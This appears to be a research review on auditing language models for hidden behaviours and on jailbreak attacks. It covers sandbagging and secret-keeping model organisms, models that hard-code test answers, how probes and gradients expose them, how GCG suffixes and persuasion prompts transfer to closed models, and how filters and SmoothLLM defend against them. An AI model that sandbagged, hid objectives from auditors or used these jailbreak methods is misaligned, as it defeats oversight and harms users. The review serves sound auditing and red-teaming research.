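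Automated attacks can provide the same sort of clue if they write readable text. One defence in Nasr and colleagues' study repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, so that the model still follows it. The search attack bypassed this defence by presenting the attacker's task as something the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted. The wording of the injection shows why repeating the request didn't help.

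## When a model hides a behaviour, does access to its internals help find it?

In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model, such as adding bananas to every recipe while denying a preference for them, and investigators try to work out what it is. Unlike people who test jailbreaks, who start from a list of requests the model should refuse, the investigators don't know what failure to look for. The researchers do know, so they can score the investigators and compare different kinds of access. This makes auditing games the nearest thing to an experiment on whether access to a model's internals helps people find its failures.

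If Casper and colleagues are right about the value of internal access, investigators who have it should be better at finding hidden behaviours. In most of the games so far, tools that read a model's activations have helped less than good black-box tools. The few tests that used gradients or further training were more encouraging.

### Games with human investigators

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the automatic scoring of its answers and to hide that it was doing so (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four auditing teams found the hidden objective.

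That score doesn't measure how much the weights helped. Someone who can search a model's training data may find documents that reveal the objective, without looking at any activations. To isolate the effect of the weights, the experiment would have to vary only whether teams had them. It would also need several teams in each condition, because some investigators are better than others.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) repeated the game with an AI agent as the investigator. The agent could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools that examine the model's internals. It found the objective 13% of the time, and 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. The increase came from more searching rather than more access, and neither figure separates the effects of the individual tools.

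In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they did worse on tests than they could, and three were honest. Another team had to identify the sandbaggers without accusing the honest models. This game is more informative because the investigators' access changed partway through.

In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. They couldn't train the models or use gradients. They classified only one of the five models correctly, when random guessing would get two or three right on average. They suspected all three honest models and judged only Cedar fit for release, although it was sandbagging on most of the tests.

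The investigators had relied mainly on prompting. They looked for prompts that raised a model's score by a surprising amount, but honest models also improved, sometimes after prompts that had nothing to do with the task. They also suspected an honest model, Yew, because it made more mistakes than they expected. Yew was a small model that the other team had padded to look larger.

The probes had pointed to Cedar. Its deception scores were high on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the probes also reacted to harmless quirks, such as one honest model's use of double negatives, and the investigators didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. They gave the wrong answer despite having useful white-box evidence.

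In the second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, which uses gradients. They trained a model on one correct worked answer and checked how much its test score rose. Cedar's scores jumped, so they correctly identified it as a sandbagger. They also correctly cleared one of the honest models, but wrongly cleared the other sandbagger, Oak, which they had suspected before. Their correct verdicts rose from one to two out of five.

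Oak sandbagged only on hacking exercises, and the investigators ran out of time to train it on one. When the researchers trained Oak on one after the game, its score on those exercises rose by about 35 percentage points. Training also raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging, by 10 points in one case, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

This is reasonable evidence that black-box access can be insufficient, and that training can reveal something that prompts and probes leave uncertain. But it comes from a single game, and the same investigators had more time as well as more access in the second phase. In a practice game with simpler models, black-box methods had caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused no honest models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar success with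 models that did not try to hide their behaviour. A person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. How well a model conceals its behaviour may therefore matter as much as how much access the investigators have.

### Getting a secret out of a model

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared black-box and white-box tools more directly. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying having it. One kind gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and the third knew the user's gender. A small language model then tried to guess the secret, with help from one tool at a time.

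When the question was direct, two black-box methods did best. One prefilled the reply with an opening such as "My secret is:". The other had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, because a model might keep a secret only when writing as the assistant. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time with the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but almost no method worked on the secret word.

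The white-box tools analyse the model's activations. The logit lens shows which words the model would predict if its calculation stopped at a middle layer. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into features, many of which people can interpret. Both tools usually improved the guesses, but by less than the best black-box methods. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, which leaves little for these tools to detect. The tools worked better on ordinary questions that the model needed the secret to answer.

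The best-performing methods are only loosely "black-box", because they require control over where the model starts writing, which customers of a closed model may not have. The study's results are therefore a reason for investigators to prefer these methods to reading activations, but not a reason to do without open weights.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they learn the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead, which let them run the game thousands of times. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and exclusively positive feedback for Anthropic employees.

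The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models. Two copies learned the behaviour from documents that described it, and two from example conversations. In each pair, one copy was more resistant to admitting the behaviour when questioned.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. There were 16 runs for each target model and configuration, or 11,648 in total.

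| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain chat) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's message, or continuing raw text | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, with another model writing varied prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's message, with varied prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
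| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Continuing raw text means giving the model text outside the usual chat format and letting it continue. This tool was no better than plain chat when the investigator had to write each prompt itself. The success rate was 58.0% when another model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results. Access was the same in both cases, so the gain came entirely from automating the search.

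The five white-box tools were the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles. Steering alters a model's activations while it runs, and activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On average, the tools helped with only one type of model.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Resistance to questioning | Average effect of a white-box tool, compared with plain chat |
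|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

The best black-box tool, which has the model continue raw text from varied prompts, also had uneven results. It succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two types of model trained on documents. Each type has 14 models, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about itself may well produce similar text when it continues a raw passage, so the overall rate partly reflects how the researchers planted the behaviours. On the hardest type of model, no tool, with or without access to internals, beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

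Sheshadri and colleagues describe two cases in which a tool made a large difference. In one, the model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. Plain chat found this in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders found it in 8, because they showed features related to regulation and criticism of governments. Activation oracles found it in 14, but two of the black-box tools found it in 15, so finding it didn't require internal access.

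The other behaviour was the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, and none of the white-box tools helped to find it. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

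### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

A poor result for a white-box tool could mean that it revealed nothing useful, or that the investigator failed to use what it revealed. Sheshadri and colleagues found several examples of the second problem, which they call the tool-to-agent gap.

One model had a habit of hard-coding the expected answers into its programs, so that they passed a set of tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and usually missed the habit. Working out an unknown behaviour from a clue is much harder than seeing that the clue fits a behaviour one already knows about.

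Misleading clues can also make a tool worse than no tool. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those. On the easiest type of model to audit, this lowered the success rate by 11 points compared with plain chat.

Black-box tools have the same problem. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator had a tool for making the model continue raw text, the investigator never used it. Another version of the tool generated prompts automatically, so the investigator didn't have to think of good ones. The summaries of test conversations clearly described one model's growing enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

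*AuditBench* therefore measures how much a tool helps this investigator. A more capable investigator might learn more from the activations, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how a tool presents its results may matter less as agents improve. The human investigators in Taylor and colleagues' game also disregarded a correct signal from their probes, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

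### Tests that used gradients

The white-box tools in *AuditBench* mostly read or alter activations, and none uses gradients to search for inputs, so their weak results are little evidence of how useful gradients are. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) included gradients in a simpler game with 720 small models.

Each model made yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of them. For example, a model might use only price and ripeness to decide whether to buy a crate of bananas, though it was also given the weight and seven other facts. The investigator, a language model, saw ten decisions and had to predict others. In some versions it also saw a gradient-based estimate of how strongly each fact affected the model's answer. The gradients here help explain decisions the model has already made, unlike in GCG.

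The researchers trained some models to explain their decisions honestly, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. The table shows how often the investigator's predictions were right.

| What the investigator saw besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's answer to a prefilled "because" | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
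| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| A refined gradient method (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

Asking the model for an explanation worked best when the explanation was honest. When the explanation was false or missing, gradients improved the predictions by about 3 to 5 points, while the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and other white-box tools made no reliable difference. The refined method's advantage grew to about 10 points with only three decisions to learn from instead of ten.

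Zhong and colleagues also examined why the tools differed and found that the gradient methods tended to pick out the facts that affected the decision. The logit lens's results mostly reflected which fact it was applied to, whether or not the rule used that fact.

The game suits gradients well because the investigator already has a list of the ten facts that might matter, which someone looking for an unknown fault in a chatbot does not have. A gradient could show that the word "Anthropic" affects how warmly a model praises an essay, but only after someone has thought to include the word and measure the praise.

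Training is another way to use gradients, and it has produced a strong result on the AuditBench models. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviours in several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B and trained a small set of extra weights that made each copy describe its own behaviour. When they attached these weights to the AuditBench models, the investigator found the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best of the earlier white-box tools. The other tools' scores differ from those in the current version of *AuditBench*, so the 59% is comparable only with the other figures from the same test.

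Shenoy and colleagues also tried the method on a copy of Marks and colleagues' model. It described 16 of the model's 52 planted habits, compared with 2 for the model on its own, but never mentioned the objective behind them. On Taylor and colleagues' two sandbaggers, 33.0% of replies reported some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that weren't sandbagging. An investigator would therefore need many replies to tell sandbaggers from other models.

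This is the best evidence from these games that the weights can reveal more than prompting does. But the method requires much more than downloading a model, because someone has to make hundreds of altered copies of a 70-billion-parameter model and train on all of them. A developer could do this with a closed model, but its customers couldn't.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Researchers plant behaviours with a short burst of narrow training, which can make white-box tools look better than they are. Cywiński and colleagues found that the first versions of some of their models had activation patterns biased towards the secret, which made white-box tools look unrealistically effective on the secret word in an earlier draft of their paper. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may also be easier to audit than ones whose faults developed more gradually.

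Planting a behaviour can also bias the results the other way. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the Pando models with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In another collection of 19 models, it also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. These are correlations, but they suggest the logit lens did badly in *Pando* partly because the original training had damaged the models.

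Shenoy and colleagues ran a small test that comes closer to the natural case. They took two AuditBench models and trained the extra weights on altered copies of each, so that the hidden behaviour was present from the start rather than added recently. The share of replies that described the behaviour fell from 22% to 8% for one model and from 26% to 10% for the other. Without the extra weights, the models never described it. Even so, it seems harder to get a model to describe a behaviour it has had from the start than one added recently.

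*Would this change your answer?* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours will also help find natural ones. The flattery, cheating and break-ins that people have found by watching models were natural, and nobody yet knows whether reading activations would have exposed them sooner. To test this, a developer could give investigators an old model whose fault was discovered only after release, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o, without telling them its history. Some would get only a chat window and others the weights. For a closed model, only the developer can run that comparison.

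## Do weaknesses found on open models carry over to closed ones?

An outsider can't compute gradients on a closed model, but can build an attack on an open-weight model and try the same text on the closed one. If that usually works, gradient research also finds weaknesses in closed models. It worked on several commercial chatbots in 2023. Since then, nonsense suffixes have mostly failed on models very different from the ones used to build them, while attacks that start from readable prompts have done better.

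Researchers can carry more than the text of an attack from one model to another. They could take the algorithm that found the text and run it on the new model, or use what they learned about why the first model fails to predict how the second will behave. They may therefore learn something that applies widely from an attack whose text works only on the first model.

### How a surrogate attack works

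Zou and colleagues used two sizes of Vicuna as their first surrogates. They didn't want a suffix that depended on the quirks of one model or one request, so they ran GCG on a combined loss:

total loss = sum of the losses for every request on every surrogate

The program started with one harmful request and added others, up to 25, once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. The team made two suffixes this way, and a third with two Guanaco models as extra surrogates. The team then attached the suffixes to 388 new requests and sent the combined prompts to five closed models. The table shows how often each model complied.

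| Closed model | Request alone | With the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | With at least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

In the last column, which other papers often quote, an attack on a request succeeds if any of four suffixes works. The fourth suffix was the other three joined together. If four suffixes each worked on 40% of requests independently, at least one would work on 87%. PaLM 2 also had eight chances to reply to each prompt, and one harmful reply counted as a success.

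Claude 2 largely resisted the suffix. The team got it to answer one request on which the suffix alone had failed by first playing a word game with it that gave key terms new names.

The figure for GPT-3.5 may be high because the suffixes were built on Vicuna, which its developers had trained on ChatGPT's replies. Zou and colleagues suggest that this training is why the suffixes worked so well on OpenAI's models. A model that has learned to imitate the target is a much better surrogate for it than most open-weight models would be.

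### Suffixes that fail on other models

Doubts arose within months. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, a paper from October 2023, reports that a suffix built on Vicuna worked much less well on other models. The most thorough test came from Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. They rebuilt the attack with the same surrogates, made three suffixes for each set of surrogates, and tried them on 13 open-weight models. They scored each suffix by the change it made:

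effect of suffix = success rate with the suffix − success rate without it

Some models comply with some harmful requests even without an adversarial suffix. If a model complies with 20% of requests without a suffix and 25% with one, the suffix accounts for 5 percentage points, not 25.

The suffixes had some effect on a few models, such as Koala 7B and MPT 7B, but the average effect was close to zero on six others, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Developers had trained those six with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse replies. The other seven models had mostly learned to refuse by imitating examples.

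Suffixes built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa, even though the two models belong to the same family. Meade and colleagues also tried two attacks that use no gradients, one of which produces fluent text, and both carried over just as unreliably. Relying on a single surrogate's output probabilities may therefore cause the same problem as relying on its gradients.

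Meade and colleagues could largely reproduce the 2023 results on the open-weight models that both studies included. They attribute their different conclusion to testing a wider range of models. Preference optimisation can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-3.5 with human preferences and the 2023 suffixes worked on it. The team gave little weight to closed models because a developer might have quietly patched them against these suffixes.

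Prompt injections transfer slightly better within a model family. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tests injections that GCG built on Qwen3-4B against seven other models, using only tasks where the injection had worked on Qwen3-4B. Roughly a quarter to a third of them worked on other Qwen models. They almost never worked on models from other families, except that one version of the attack succeeded 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

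One would most expect gradient attacks to carry over when they use images, since pixels suit gradients well. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested more than 40 open-weight models that accept both images and text, including 18 they had made themselves. Their altered images reliably jailbroke the models used to build them but had little or no effect on any others. Sharing the component that processes images, or the underlying language model, made no difference.

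In the study, attacks partly transferred in two cases: between models that had started out identical and then trained on slightly different data, and between snapshots of one model at different stages of training. Using many such near-copies as surrogates made attacks on a chosen target considerably more successful. Outsiders have no near-copies of a closed model, so mostly only its developer could use this method. Attacks that succeeded fully on the surrogate were almost useless on other models, so an attack's strength on a surrogate is a poor measure of how well it will transfer.

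### Searching too hard on one model

A suffix can overfit its surrogate and then work less well on closed models. Zou and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023. As GCG ran, the suffix worked better on closed models for about the first half of the search and then worse, even though the loss on the surrogates was still falling slowly.

*AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar pattern when researchers moved suffixes between requests instead of between models. Poorly optimised GCG suffixes worked on 71.3% of new requests, compared with 46.3% for well-optimised ones. The test used only 15 suffixes, so the gap could partly be due to chance.

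Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, attribute poor transfer between models to the target phrase. Suppose a researcher wants a model to say that the capital of France is Banana, and requires the reply to begin "Sure, the capital is Banana". One model might naturally write "The capital of France is Banana", and another might put the name in bold. GCG has to find a suffix that makes the surrogate produce the exact wording required, and the tokens that achieve this may depend on how the surrogate tends to phrase its replies and have no effect on another model.

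Their method changes the prompt to explicitly ask the model to begin with the chosen text, and changes the loss to cover only the first few tokens of that text. They built attacks on Llama 3 8B using 20 requests, tested them on 200, and repeated the whole process three times.

| Target | Ordinary GCG (slightly improved) | With both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (the surrogate) | 31.5% | 85.2% |
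| Qwen2 7B | 31.5% | 87.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 17.8% | 88.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.2% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 13.5% |

Across all seven targets, including one not shown here, the average rose from 18.4% to 50.3%. Asking for the opening in words accounted for nearly all of the gain. That change alone brought the average to 44.8%, while shortening the loss alone gave 14.1%, worse than ordinary GCG. So the most useful change was a readable instruction, similar to the requests for eager openings that people had been writing by hand since 2023. Yang and colleagues make a good case that the objective had kept attacks that carry over from being found. But the attacks still seldom worked on GPT-4 or on the open-weight models with the strongest safety training.

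High average success rates in this literature often depend on old or weak targets. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports that a suffix built on Vicuna succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models.

### Results on recent closed models

In the widest recent test, *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) developed attacks on a single surrogate, Qwen2.5 14B, and tested them on 45 other models. It started with 169 readable attack prompts written by a language model, each built around a tactic such as persuasion or a fictional scenario. A gradient search on the surrogate adjusted the embeddings of part of each prompt and of 20 added tokens. The program then replaced each adjusted embedding with the nearest real token, producing text that anyone could send.

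That last step usually ruins an embedding attack, but in a separate check it lowered the success rate only from 37.1% to 30.3%, probably because the search penalised moving far from the starting point.

The search ran in two versions, and for some targets the table gives their average. The middle column shows how often the prompts worked on each model before the gradient search.

| Target | Before the search | After the search on the surrogate |
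|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | not reported | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | not reported | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.1 (closed) | not reported | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | not reported | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B (open) | 23.8% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (open) | 18.8% | 41.9% |
| Vicuna 7B (open) | 39.6% | 64.8% |
| OpenChat 3.6 8B (open) | 10.2% | 67.7% |

These rates are far from zero, even on closed models released in late 2025. It is unclear how much the gradients contributed, because the prompts already used tactics that work by themselves. On the open-weight models, the search added between 0 and 57 points. Without the missing figures, nobody can tell whether the gradient search or the persuasion worked on Gemini 3 Pro.

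Closed models didn't always resist attacks better than open ones. Attacks succeeded less often on Llama 3.2 11B than on Gemini 3 Pro. They also didn't reliably succeed on models from the surrogate's own family, and worked more often on Vicuna than on the surrogate's smaller sibling. On OpenChat 3.6, attacks optimised on the surrogate worked far better than those the same program had optimised on OpenChat itself, which succeeded 24.6% of the time. This result is hard to explain, and relying on the exact percentages would be a mistake.

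Comparing the two versions of the search also suggests overfitting. The version that did better on the surrogate (71.6% versus 48.4%) did worse on all 45 other models.

Plain suffixes did much worse in *Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026), which tested GCG suffixes as a baseline on seven large models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Out of 520 harmful requests, the suffixes worked on at most about one per model. A prompting attack that disguises the request as a programming task had an average success rate of 71.9% on the same models.

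Closed services put filters around their models that a downloaded surrogate doesn't have, and these filters stop some attacks. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found average attack success rates of 31% to 51% on five open-weight models and 11% to 42% on nine closed ones. In the individual cases it examined, some attacks triggered the closed services' content moderation. The averages aren't strictly comparable, because four of the 19 attacks, including GCG, ran only on the open-weight models.

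However, filters don't seem to be the main reason that GCG suffixes fail. Two of the seven models in Hoang and colleagues' test, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3.2, have open weights, and the suffixes did no better on them. Either the suffixes had stopped working or they had never suited those models. Nonsense suffixes found on open models therefore carry over poorly to closed ones, and an outsider who finds one has learned little about a closed model until she has tried it there.

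### Why small models can mislead

Researchers usually choose small surrogate models because they take less compute to run. Tan and colleagues found that GCG did far worse on the largest of their three models, which has 20 billion parameters. They suggest that a larger model has a more complicated optimization landscape, which makes the search harder, but the models also came from different developers, which may explain some of the difference. The gap also depended on the type of request. On harmful coding requests, GCG succeeded 66.1% and 63.4% of the time on the two small models and 12.3% of the time on the large one, which was three times the large model's rate on ordinary harmful requests.

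Wu and colleagues attacked several sizes within one family and found no steady decline. On Qwen2.5, the stronger version of their search had these success rates:

| Parameters | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 38.4% | 19.8% | 51.2% | 57.8% | 71.6% | 26.4% |

The Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families also peaked in the middle. Tests on small models can make larger ones look either less safe or safer than they are. For example, Qwen2.5 would seem fairly safe to a researcher who tested only the 1.5-billion-parameter version, but fairly unsafe to one who tested only the 14-billion-parameter version.

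Some weaknesses don't exist in small models, because they depend on an ability those models lack, such as reading an encoding. Someone who tries a request in Morse code on a model that can't read it will conclude that the attack doesn't work, and may never try it on one that reads Morse code.

Hoang and colleagues have the best measurements of such a weakness. They tested 30 open-weight models with a prompting attack that exploits a model's ability to recognise harmful text. The better a model was at judging whether text was harmful, the more often the attack worked, with a correlation of 0.80. It almost never worked on Llama 3.2 1B or Qwen3 0.6B, but it worked more than 80% of the time on several of the newest and largest models. A researcher who tested only those two small models would have missed the weakness, although the attack worked 82.8% of the time on another small model, Qwen2.5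 3B.

Larger open-weight models should be better stand-ins for closed ones, and some direct evidence supports this. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes conversational attacks that a program evolved on one open-weight model and replayed on others. Attacks evolved on weaker models often failed on the largest one, so the paper recommends using larger models to develop attacks. Following that recommendation makes research more expensive, and low cost was one of the main reasons for using open-weight models.

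### Taking the algorithm instead

An attack algorithm can work on a new model even if none of the outputs it produced for earlier models do. In *Claudini*, AI agents developed attack algorithms on small models with random target strings, and these algorithms later worked on a much larger model of a different kind. Wu and colleagues likewise ran one program separately on dozens of open-weight models, and it raised the success rate on all of them, though by very different amounts.

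An attack can fail even when the attacker has the model's weights. When Meade and colleagues ran GCG directly on Llama 2 13B, the resulting suffixes raised the success rate by only 4 points on average. But Yang and colleagues nearly tripled the success rate on Llama 3 8B by improving the objective, without a new kind of search, so such failures may reflect the objective more than the model.

The evidence that algorithms carry over is much stronger than the evidence that suffixes do. But a gradient algorithm needs gradients from the new model, and for a closed model only the developer has them. Public research on open-weight models can therefore give developers good tools for testing their own models in private, though it doesn't reveal the results of those tests. On closed models, outsiders can rerun only the algorithms that work from a model's replies.

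### Taking the explanation

Suffixes that look different may exploit something that many models share. *SALSA* (2026) supports this idea. Its generator, trained on suffixes built on three open-weight models, produced new ones for other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The paper takes its results as a sign that suffixes have a common structure. But an older generator's success on GPT-4o depended sharply on which models its training suffixes came from, so only some models may share that structure.

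Hoang and colleagues came closer to testing an explanation. They thought that skill at recognising harm caused the weakness they had found, so they trained four open-weight models to be better or worse at it. When Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at judging harm fell from 79.4% to 71.0%, the attack's success rate fell from 81.1% to 24.4%. When its accuracy rose to 81.9%, the success rate rose to 90.3%. Results for the other three models moved in the same direction, but their accuracy changed less, and lowering it reduced the attack's success rate by less than 4 percentage points.

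This experiment required changing the weights, so nobody could have run it through a chat window. Its implications for closed models were mostly correct. The attack worked on 99.0% of requests with GPT-5 Chat and 93.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both more capable than any of the four models in the experiment. This is one attack and one explanation, but it carried over better than any adversarial suffix has to recent closed models.

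The explanation worked less well for models that reason before they answer. The attack succeeded on 33.7% of requests when GPT-5 reasoned briefly and on about half when it reasoned longer. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from the same developer, longer reasoning cut the attack's success rate to 0.2%. A researcher relying on the open model would have wrongly expected longer reasoning to make GPT-5 safer.

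## Have defences been fitted to gradient attacks?

A developer who knows AI failures mainly from published gradient attacks may build defences that stop those attacks and little else. Some defences fit this description. In image recognition, several looked strong only because they spoiled the attacker's gradients. For language models, some defences detect or scramble the kind of gibberish that GCG produces. But defences tested only on old jailbreaks in plain language have failed in much the same way, so gradients can't be the whole explanation.

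### Defences that hid the gradient

Suppose a program measures how yellow a banana is on a scale from 0 to 1, rounds the reading down to the nearest tenth, and labels the banana ripe if the result is at least 0.7. A reading of 0.69 rounds down to 0.6, so the label is unripe. Raising the reading to 0.691 doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient there is zero. The gradient is zero everywhere except where the rounded value jumps, and there it doesn't exist. An attacker who relied on the gradient would conclude that no small change could alter the label, but raising the reading to 0.70 does.

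The rounding has removed the slope that leads to the weak spot, but not the weak spot itself. An attacker can run the real program and compute the gradient as if the rounding were absent. She then follows that gradient by raising the reading, and soon crosses the step.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand attackers with white-box access, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradients that a defence makes useless to an attacker. The researchers broke six of these seven completely and one partly. The other two defences trained the model on adversarial examples, and the researchers couldn't reduce the robustness that the defences' developers had reported.

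One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, closely resembles the banana program. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Under an existing attack, a model with this encoding classified 50% of altered images correctly. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's steps with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%. When the developers also trained the model on adversarial examples, its accuracy was 80% under their own attack but 30% under the new one. A model given the same kind of training without the encoding did better, so the encoding had weakened the model even though it seemed to make it much stronger.

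Another defence randomly resized and padded each image, which made the gradient for one version unreliable for the next. Averaging gradients over many random versions reduced accuracy under attack from 32.8% to zero.

Some of these defences blocked gradients by accident. In each case, the developers wrongly concluded that there were no errors because a search had found none. However, Athalye and colleagues broke the defences with better gradient attacks, so this history is a poor reason to abandon gradients.

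### Filters for improbable text

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, so a developer can try to block them by measuring how improbable a prompt is. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict. For a prompt of n tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + …]

Suppose a model gives each token in a 20-token question a probability of 0.1, and each token in a 20-token suffix a probability of 0.0001. The log perplexity is 2.3 for the question, 9.2 for the suffix and about 5.8 for the combined prompt. A filter with a threshold of 5 would block it. A stricter version checks ten tokens at a time, so a long fluent question can't lower the average enough to hide a short suffix.

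*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* reports tests of both versions of the filter on five small open-weight models. At most 1% of GCG's prompts got past the plain filter, and none got past the stricter one. The plain filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, and the stricter one flagged 9%. According to the paper, these rates are too high for the filters to block flagged prompts outright.

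The threshold was the highest perplexity of any harmful request in AdvBench, so by design every request on that list passed the filter when it came without a suffix. The filter flags strange text, which doesn't include harmful requests in plain English. A role-play prompt or a persuasive message can pass for the same reason.

The same researchers tried to get past the filter by adding perplexity to GCG's loss. With a small weight on perplexity, nearly all the suffixes passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the stricter one, and the attack worked about as well as using no suffix. They suggested that filters might protect language models better than they had protected image classifiers. But the result may be due as much to GCG's weakness as to the filter's strength, since GCG was poor at producing text that was both fluent and effective, while people who write jailbreaks by hand produce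 fluent text easily.

Google's results with prompt injection were similar. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked "extremely well" against an attack that produces unreadable tokens and poorly against one that produces readable text. It also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can set off false alarms.

Such a filter is fitted to gibberish rather than to gradient attacks, so it should also catch nonsense that an attacker found by random search, and it may miss a fluent prompt found with gradients.

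### Scrambling the prompt

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) exploits another property of GCG's suffixes, which is that they stop working after a few typos. Changing about a tenth of a suffix's characters could cut its success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM therefore makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and has the model answer them all. It then checks whether each answer is jailbroken and returns one that agrees with the majority.

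Voting magnifies the difference between fragile and sturdy attacks. Suppose SmoothLLM makes ten altered copies of a prompt and returns a harmful answer only if at least six copies produce one. If each copy of a fragile attack has a 20% chance of working, the attack succeeds 0.6% of the time. If each copy of a sturdier attack has an 80% chance, that attack succeeds 97% of the time, more often than it would with a single altered copy. A persuasive message is likely to be sturdy, because a reader can still understand it with a few wrong letters.

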